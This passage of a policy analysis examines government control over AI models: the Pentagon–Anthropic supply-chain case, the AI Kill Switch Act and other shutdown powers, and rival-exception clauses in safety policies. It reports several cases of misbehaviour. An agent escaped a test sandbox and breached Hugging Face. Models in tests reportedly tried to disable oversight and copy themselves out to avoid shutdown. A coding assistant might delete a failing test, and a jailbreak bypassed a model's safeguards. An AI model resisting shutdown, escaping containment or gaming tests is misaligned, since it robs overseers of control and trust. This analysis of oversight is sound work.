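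Before this dispute, Mehra criticised President Biden's use of the Act in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests. Mehra argues that this stretched a law about producing and acquiring goods into a general power to regulate, and also thinks presidents went too far when they applied the Act to meat plants and baby formula. Hegseth's threat had a clearer connection to defence than Biden's reporting rules did, but Anthropic was already supplying the Pentagon, so the threat had little to do with a shortage.

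### The designation and the courts

Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Hegseth did not use the Act. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave some up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, supported by a four-page memo written the day before.

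Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two supply-chain statutes.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on risks in national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | Blocked the government's actions temporarily | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
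| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. The statute covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no good reason to expect that from Anthropic. The statute also requires the Pentagon to conclude that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the record didn't show that officials had considered any. The statute did not allow Hegseth to ban contractors from unrelated business with the company.

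The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied heavily on officials' conduct. Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential days before he called it a threat. The day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed the company to say they were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. It also changed its explanation, first citing a fear that the company would switch Claude off during an operation, then a fear that it would supply a poisoned update.

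The appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the statute to mean that a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product is not a supply-chain risk.

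The Pentagon's practical concern deserves more weight than its sabotage theory. An official testified that Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits, which no commander would want to do during a missile attack. Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces depend on. But the Pentagon could have solved this by buying from another company, and Anthropic's chief executive had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

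Lin's ruling and the Washington decision both remain in effect, so the Pentagon has a valid designation under one statute while the wider ban stays blocked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases.

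Neither case tests the Defense Production Act. The threat to use it still gave the Pentagon leverage, because Anthropic had to prepare for being either compelled to supply the military or excluded from supplying it.

### Compulsory licences for patents

Health law has a more developed way to override a company's control of something the public needs. A compulsory licence lets a government, or a manufacturer it chooses, use a patented invention without the owner's consent. Article 31 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, sets the conditions:

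- The government must normally try to negotiate first. It can skip this step in a national emergency, but must then notify the owner as soon as reasonably practicable.
- The owner receives adequate payment, based on the economic value of the licence.
- The licence covers only the purpose for which the government granted it, and mainly supplies the domestic market.
- It must be open to termination once the circumstances behind it have ended and are unlikely to return.
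- The owner can have both the licence and the payment reviewed by a court or another independent authority.

Brazil used this power in May 2007 for efavirenz, an HIV drug made by Merck, after talks over the price failed. The licence allowed public, non-commercial use for five years, with a 1.5% royalty to Merck. Brazil first imported cheaper copies from India. Its own laboratory didn't start producing the drug until 2009, because permission to use a patent doesn't include the owner's manufacturing know-how. In 2012 the government renewed the licence for another five years.

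In December 2025, the EU adopted a regulation on compulsory licensing in crises that lets the European Commission grant one licence for the whole Union, instead of leaving each country to issue its own. The Commission can't set the licence's trigger or end date alone. It can act only after EU institutions have activated an emergency or crisis mode under certain other EU laws, and the licence can't outlast that mode. Voluntary agreements come first, and the owner has a chance to comment and receives payment.

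### What carries over to a model

A compulsory patent licence gives permission to use knowledge that is already public, whereas model weights are valuable largely because they are secret. Neither TRIPS nor the EU regulation provides a way to make a company hand over trade secrets, so a government would need a different legal power to obtain a model. It could demand either access to the model on the developer's servers or its own copy of the weights. The conditions on compulsory patent licences suit server access much better than a transfer of the weights.

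| Condition | Access on the developer's servers | A copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Works, since the developer has to open the account | Works, since the developer has to hand over the file |
| Payment | Officials can base it on normal prices | Hard to set, because the price has to reflect the risk of theft |
| Limited purpose | The developer or an outside auditor can check the logs | The developer can't see what the government does |
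| End date | The developer closes the account | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone |
| Later review | A court can stop further use | A court can order deletion but may be unable to verify it |

An intelligence agency won't want a private company to read the logs of its questions, so a government could let an auditor with security clearance inspect them instead. The government might also need the model on an isolated network, which makes access harder to withdraw.

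Claude Gov already works this way. Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and then can't see the questions, change the model or shut it down. The usage policy that caused the dispute was therefore only a contractual promise. If the Pentagon had broken it, Anthropic might never have found out and would have had no technical way to stop the use.

Once a government has a model's weights, the developer's main remaining leverage is withholding the next version. Anthropic can't update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement. An old copy gradually loses value as better models appear, but it doesn't become harmless. A government that compels a developer to hand over weights for a 90-day emergency should assume that it, or whoever steals them, will still have them after the 90 days end.

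## Orders to slow or stop a model

Two models went offline within hours of the June export order, but officials and Anthropic had to work out the procedure as they went. Governments have much more practice at stopping other technologies quickly. US cybersecurity officials order federal agencies to disconnect vulnerable software, and aviation regulators ground aircraft. Lawmakers in Washington, Sacramento and London have proposed similar powers over AI.

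### Disconnecting software and grounding aircraft

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, can issue a binding emergency directive to civilian federal agencies when a known or reasonably suspected threat puts their systems at serious risk. The power doesn't cover private companies or military and intelligence systems.

In January 2024, attackers were exploiting flaws in Ivanti products that let employees connect to office networks from elsewhere. CISA responded in stages:

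1. On 19 January it ordered agencies to install the vendor's temporary fix by the end of 22 January and to look for signs of a break-in.
2. Attackers found ways around the fix. On 31 January CISA ordered agencies to disconnect the products by the end of 2 February.
3. An agency could reconnect a device after resetting it, installing a patched version, and replacing any passwords, keys and certificates that attackers might have stolen.

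CISA put the conditions for reconnecting in the same document as the order to disconnect, so every agency knew on the first day what it had to do to get its equipment back online. CISA was much slower to retire its old directives. In January 2026 it closed ten at once, including one from January 2019.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX affected far more people. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, flight control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the EU on 12 March. The same day, the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said the agency had no basis for grounding it.

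The FAA changed its mind on 13 March, after satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths. Its order banned further passenger flights immediately but let aircraft already in the air finish their journeys. The order had no end date. The FAA lifted it 20 months later, in November 2020, and published a list of what each airline had to do first: install new software, move some wiring, test the sensors and retrain its pilots.

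These orders were workable for three reasons. Officials knew who had to act, because agencies keep inventories of their software and every airliner is on a register. Recipients knew how to carry out the orders, since airlines take aircraft out of service every day for maintenance. And engineers could describe a repaired device or aircraft precisely enough for an inspector to check it.

Officials may have the legal power to stop something and still be unwilling to use it. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The agency already had the power to ground the aircraft, so a better statute would not have helped.

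### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would give CISA a similar role for AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The secretary of homeland security would formally hold the powers and exercise them through CISA's director.

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill if it meets three conditions:

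- it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one;
- it offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar;
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The revenue condition could exempt the newest models. A model released this year earned nothing last year, so if officials count revenue model by model, it would be exempt until at least the following January. Counting revenue for a whole product line, such as every version of Claude, would avoid this. CISA could also fix the problem when it updates the definitions of covered companies and systems, which the bill requires it to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

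Within the same 90 days, CISA would have to require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. CISA must also consider requiring the ability to take graduated measures, which companies would use when there is credible evidence that an incident might happen:

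- slowing the model, or limiting its users or computing power;
- disabling a particular capability;
- suspending the model;
- shutting it down;
- moving services that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

The emergency power has a narrower trigger than these measures. CISA can issue an order only after the secretary determines, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a covered incident "has occurred". A credible risk isn't enough. There are four kinds of covered incident:

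- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

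Only the second kind requires any harm, so the numbers matter less than they seem to. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes loss of control as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer didn't intend, but the bill's definition doesn't mention risk. The definition gives examples, such as a model that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting or gains access to its own weights, but isn't limited to them. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make its program appear to work might qualify.

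An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must preserve the weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA must then verify compliance, for example through an inspection, and the secretary must report to Congress. Preserving the weights is sensible because deleting a dangerous model in a hurry would also destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

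The company can challenge an order, but has to obey it in the meantime. The table shows the deadlines if CISA issued an order at noon on Monday 1 March 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 3 March, noon | The company's 48 hours to petition for reconsideration run out |
| Monday 8 March | The five days to decide a petition filed on 3 March run out; if there is no answer, the petition fails |
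| Friday 30 April | The company's 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington for review run out |
| After that | The order continues |

The text sets no expiry date for an order. It doesn't require CISA to renew an order, specify what the company must fix, or lift the order once the danger has passed. It also sets no deadline for the court's decision. CISA could keep a model offline for a year by doing nothing, and could reject the petition by not responding to it.

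A company that violates the emergency provisions faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. Both penalties require notice and an opportunity for a hearing first. The smallest company covered earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so a daily penalty of $20 million would be ruinous. But a company that earns $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, might find it cheaper to pay. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which would probably matter more to a company of that size.

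In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, someone would have to reintroduce it. Lieu will then be better placed to promote it, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

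### Testing the trigger on two incidents

In July, an autonomous agent running on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* quotes OpenAI as saying this happened during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced attacks so it could measure their abilities.

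*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) cites this incident and the June dispute over Fable 5 as reasons for the bill. It says the bill addresses the problems behind both, but the bill's text may well cover neither.

| Condition | The Hugging Face breach | The Fable 5 bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Offered to others | Only in part, because one of the models was unreleased | Yes |
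| $500 million in revenue the year before | None, if counted model by model | None, if counted model by model |
| Outside structured testing | Doubtful, because the breach began in a test | Doubtful, because researchers found the bypass |
| A covered incident | Probably loss of control, if the testing exclusion doesn't apply | Probably not |

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and the bill's definition requires a controlled environment. CISA could therefore argue that the exclusion ended when the agent escaped. OpenAI could reply that the agent was still carrying out "structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Lawyers would be arguing over whether the exclusion applied while officials were trying to contain a break-in.

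The drafters had good reason to exclude tests, because a company that risked a shutdown every time a tester got a model to misbehave would test less. But that reason doesn't apply once a test harms an outsider. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the drafters probably didn't have this incident in mind. Congress could fix the text by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment and by covering models that a company uses only internally.

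The Fable 5 case fails for a different reason. In the reported bypass, people got around the safeguards and the model did what they asked. It didn't resist a shutdown or hide anything, and nobody had shown that the bypass led to deaths or major damage. Calling it a loss of control because Anthropic never intended the model to help with such requests would make every successful jailbreak a loss of control, and there are many. The bill lets CISA change which companies and systems are covered, but not what counts as an incident.

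Congressman Ted Lieu's office also quotes a supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who says the bill lets the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe. That description would cover a serious jailbreak, but under the bill as written, officials must wait for an incident.

### Proposals in California and Britain

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a shutdown capability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A draft of its successor, SB 53, would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but not to maintain that ability, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. Newsom has since revived the "kill switch" idea, Kuang (2026) reported in September in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

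California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, asked officials whether a switch for frontier models would be technically feasible and effective. It also asked about having an independent organisation regularly check that the switch works, and about widening incident reports to include loss of control. The officials had until 16 November to answer.

Their recommendations came out on 18 November. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and companies would need independently verified plans for containing their models. The state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous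 OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Developers would also have to show that they can shut a model down, and the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

Making the state order a last resort lets the developer act first, but it could also waste time. On 12 June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the company had refused to act. A law that allows an order only after a refusal should specify how long a company has to respond, perhaps one hour for an attack in progress and two days for a flaw that nobody has exploited.

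These recommendations are not yet law. On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could begin administrative work before the legislature passes the bills (KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026)). On 7 December, lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems (KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026)). Preparing early could save months, but an executive order can't give the state a power over private companies that the legislature hasn't granted. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "real shutdown authority".

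The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, could complicate this. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better. Broadband Breakfast's list of the barred duties doesn't include a shutdown power, but California officials would need the incident reports to know when to use that power.

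In spring 2026, Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk to life, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data-centre operators would have to install equipment to carry out such orders and hold regular emergency exercises. After an incident, they would have to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before resuming.

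The government would have to give operators as much notice as possible, so that they could challenge an order in the High Court. That is more generous than the American bill, though in a fast attack the notice might be only a few minutes. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, but the government had not endorsed it, and backbench amendments rarely become law without government support.

An order to a data centre could stop a model whose developer is abroad, unknown or uncooperative. But one building may host hundreds of customers, including hospitals and shops with no connection to the model, and shutting down the whole building could do them a lot of unnecessary damage. A minister would therefore need the power to order the operator to turn off only particular machines.

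### The EU power and Amodei's proposal

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission would probably use this power over weeks or months. It may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and can make the provider's promises binding instead of imposing its own measures. To order a company to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission needs serious and substantiated concerns from an evaluation of the model. This requirement makes a mistaken order less likely, but the Commission has no special procedure for a two-hour emergency. Withdrawing a model from the market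 also does little about a model that a company is still testing internally.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the government to be able to act before a model exists. The legislation he outlined in November would let officials block training they consider too risky. It would also require developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. No bill has yet been based on his outline, and he runs one of the companies it would regulate.

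Stopping a training run doesn't disrupt hospitals or other outside users, because nobody outside the company uses the model yet. But it is much harder to justify with evidence than stopping a model already in use. Officials would have to predict what an unfinished model will be able to do, and a mistaken order would be difficult to expose because the model might never be finished.

| Power | Who receives the order | What starts it | Status in December 2026 |
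|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies | A covered incident has occurred | In a House committee |
| UK amendment | Operators of data centres or AI systems | A catastrophic risk | Proposed without government backing |
| California recommendations | AI companies that won't contain a system | An emergency | Bills introduced on 7 December |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Providers of general-purpose models | The Commission considers a measure necessary and appropriate | In force |
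| Amodei's proposal | Frontier developers | Officials consider training too risky | Published outline |

### Practical limits of a shutdown

Businesses build services on top of models, so a shutdown can harm people who have never heard of the model. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' records before surgery. If it is shut down at 9 a.m., doctors have to read the full records, and some operations will be late. The hospital could switch to an earlier version, as the American bill suggests, but somebody has to test that version with the hospital's software first, and it might have the same flaw.

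Slowing a model down is less disruptive than stopping it, but it suits only some threats. It could give staff time to stop thousands of agents that are acting without permission. It would help much less against a careful attacker. If the attacker needs an hour of the model's time to find a flaw in a bank's software, running the model at half speed gives the bank one more hour, and it slows the model just as much for every hospital that uses it. Suspending suspicious accounts or disabling certain cybersecurity functions would usually work better here.

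Copies that someone other than the developer runs are harder to slow or stop, because an order has to reach whoever runs each one. Developers often let cloud companies sell access to their models, and governments may run a copy on an isolated network that the developer can't control. The American bill could cover a cloud company that sells access to a model, but only if the company earns enough from doing so.

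The bill has a larger gap if a model copies itself onto rented computers. CISA could act, because a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights counts as loss of control. But CISA can issue an order only to the covered company involved in the incident, which would normally be the developer. The company renting out the computers, which can switch them off, might not be covered. A power over data centres, like the British one, fits this case much better.

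Models with downloadable weights largely fall outside the American bill. A developer that gives its model away does not earn $500 million from it, and a download may not count as a hosted service. When CISA updates the definitions, it would have to consider how companies release weights. Even then, CISA could at most stop the developer's own service and try to get hosting sites to remove the file. That might still be worthwhile in the first hour after a release, when few people have downloaded the weights.

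A shutdown procedure that nobody has practised may fail. The American bill requires companies to be able to stop a model but doesn't require drills, so the first full attempt might happen during an attack. A company could practise by shutting the model down in one region for ten minutes on a quiet night, to learn how long this takes, which customers' backups don't work, and whether any copies are still running. The British exercises and the Californian demonstrations would be better than the American bill in this respect.

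The staff also need to be able to carry out the order without the model's help. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which supports the bill, says advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid a shutdown. Staff can cut the power to a server without the model's cooperation, but if a developer uses AI agents to manage its servers, those agents could control the tools the staff need.

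The switch itself is a target for attackers. If hospitals, banks and water utilities rely on one model, an attacker who can send a fake shutdown command can disrupt all of them at once. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally caused similar disruption in July 2024, when it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Requiring two people at the AI company to confirm an order would make the switch slightly slower but much harder to abuse.

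### Speech and arbitrary use

Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warns that the American bill would let the government shut down AI technology "on a whim". This objection is serious because the definition of loss of control is vague. For example, a chatbot might criticise the president during an election although its developer has told it to stay neutral. An official could argue that the chatbot disobeyed its instructions in a high-stakes setting, and use this to justify taking it offline a week before people vote.

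Shutting down a model restricts the speech of its developer and of the people who use it to write, learn and publish. American courts are especially suspicious of orders that block speech before it happens. A political motive for such an order is also plausible, since one of the two courts in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon found that the government had punished the company for its speech.

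Supporters can point to the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding a law that would ban TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices accepted that Congress was worried about a foreign government collecting Americans' data, and that this concern was unrelated to what people said on the app. An order against a model that sabotages its own shutdown would have a similar justification, but an order against the election chatbot would not, because the official would be objecting to its answers.

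They also argue that the law has a gap. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models when something goes wrong. According to Lieu's office, 86% of voters in a poll by the AI Policy Institute supported requiring companies to have this ability. The poll is good evidence that people want developers to be able to shut down their models, but it doesn't show whether they want a cabinet secretary to have that power.

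A better defence of the bill is that it constrains officials more than Commerce was constrained in June, when it restricted Anthropic's models. The bill requires officials to determine that an incident has occurred, respond proportionately, answer a petition within days and report to Congress, and it sends challenges directly to a named court. Commerce had to do none of this. Lieu's office complains that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law". But the bill leaves that law in place, and its trigger probably doesn't cover a jailbreak, so officials facing another case like Fable 5 would have good reason to send another export letter.

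## Exception clauses in companies' own safety policies

Developers decide whether to train a model, use it internally and sell it long before officials consider stopping it. The leading developers publish policies on which safeguards models need as their abilities grow. Anthropic, for example, promises strong filters and protection against theft for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon.

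Several of these policies also say that the company may loosen its own safeguards if a competitor has released a dangerous model without them. This is an unusual reason for an exception. A drug company, for example, can't skip a trial because a rival skipped one.

### What three companies allow themselves

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The policy made an exception for "a situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would publish its reasons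 as far as possible.

In October 2024 Anthropic lowered this bar. It said it might weaken its own safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the risk. If it weakened its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection.

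Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from a stricter list of what the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

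The rewrite reversed the burden of proof. Before, Anthropic had to point to a reckless rival in order to lower its safeguards. Now it is committed to delaying a model only if it has good evidence about its rivals, in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
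- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protection is at least as good.

Neither commitment applies if even one close rival is careless about safety, or is too secretive for Anthropic to tell whether it is. The first commitment will rarely apply anyway, because US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei.

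According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on what it expects from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. Anthropic has therefore declared the threshold met without naming a model that the two commitments would cover.

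If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because other companies pose the same risk, its policy requires it to publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how this affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve it.

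OpenAI's clause is closer to a conventional exception. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, models with "High" capabilities need adequate safeguards before release, and those with "Critical" capabilities need them during development too. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote when it announced that version. It set four conditions:

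- OpenAI rigorously confirms that the risk has changed;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it concludes that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. But the company was also rewriting the framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so the clause may change.

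Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, and that its adoption of them "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. This wording doesn't specify how many rivals have to fall short, or by how much, and doesn't commit the company to announcing its decision.

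### How one release can lower two standards

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, each have a policy that lets them relax their safeguards if the other does. Strict safeguards are expensive, and Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Relaxed safeguards make a disaster more likely, which would hurt both companies through lawsuits, lost trust and hasty laws. The table gives invented monthly payoffs, with A's first.

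| | B stays strict | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays strict** | 10, 10 | 3, 8 |
| **A relaxes** | 8, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B stays strict, A gets 10 by staying strict and 8 by relaxing, so it does best to stay strict. If B relaxes, A gets 5 by relaxing too and 3 by staying strict, so it does better to follow. A single release by B with relaxed safeguards, perhaps because its management is short of money, therefore lowers both companies' payoffs from 10 to 5. Neither will go back alone, since its payoff would fall to 3. They would have to tighten their safeguards together, and an agreement to do so might raise competition-law problems.

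A mistaken belief can have the same result. With these numbers, A should relax only if it thinks B has probably done so, meaning a chance above 50%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that B has relaxed. A hears a rumour of it in 80% of cases where it is true and 20% of cases where it is false. After hearing the rumour, A should put the chance at only 31%:

**0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 0.31**

A should stay strict, but a manager who wants to save money might treat the rumour as proof. If an outside evaluator with access to B catches 90% of real cases and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others, its warnings would be right about 83% of the time. Outside confirmation therefore prevents most mistaken relaxations while still letting A respond to real cases.

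A company with no inside access will struggle to "rigorously confirm" anything about a rival's safeguards, since even people with extensive access can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold for faster progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. It calculated from the company's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, where the threshold is 2, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned the other way.

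Public notice matters most when a company can gain by relaxing its rules alone. Suppose doing so earned 12 a month instead of 8. Each company would then be tempted to relax whatever the other did, and an exception clause could deter B from going first, because B would know that A would follow. Staying strict for a year earns B 120. If B relaxes secretly for *d* months before A finds out and follows, B earns 12*d* + 5(12 − *d*), which is more than 120 only if *d* is more than about 8.6. If B had to announce the change within a month, it would earn at most 67.

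The table leaves out the people a misused model would harm. They suffer more when both companies relax their safeguards, so carrying out a threat to follow a rival would hurt the people the threat is meant to protect. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer limits the damage. If every company made and kept that promise, the industry's standards could not fall below those of the least careful developer, although an even less careful newcomer could lower them again. The promise is also hard to apply because safeguards differ in kind. One company might have better filters while another has better protection against theft.

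### Does one company's restraint help?

The case for these clauses is good when attackers can easily switch models. If a rival has released a model that writes working attack code for anyone who asks, filters on an equally capable model stop few attackers but still obstruct engineers trying to fix flaws. The company with the filters also loses customers to its rival, which leaves it less money for safety research.

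Each company's contribution to risk can look small even when the total is large. Suppose four developers each relax their safeguards after a reckless release, and each adds 5% to the risk. Each could argue that its own change wasn't meaningful, but together they would raise the risk by about 22%. A company that wants to release a product is also a poor judge of whether attackers already have a good substitute for it.

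Amodei thinks one company can influence the others. In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterwards. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic thereby pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

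Amodei's account and the reasoning behind the February rewrite are compatible if companies copy practices that are easy to adopt but not burdensome ones. A rival may copy a testing method to attract staff but will be less willing to copy a three-month pause. Anthropic's policy makes a similar distinction. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at comparable cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

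### What the law adds

California's SB 53 makes some of these promises enforceable. A large frontier developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes and review it at least once a year. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, according to the text reproduced by AGORA. The law also prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

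This duty also applies to exception clauses. If OpenAI's published framework allows weaker safeguards only after a public acknowledgement, relaxing them in secret would break the law as well as the policy. But a company that follows a loose clause still complies with its framework, and because it hasn't changed the text, the duty to justify changes may never apply. The law therefore gives developers a reason to write vague exceptions. It also sets no minimum standard for safeguards (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

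The 30-day deadline also lets a developer weaken its safeguards on 1 March and wait until 31 March to explain why. That is soon enough to discourage secret cheating in the example above, but too late to protect anyone harmed in the first week. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft, and only the attorney general can seek it. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, so bad publicity would probably deter it more than a fine.

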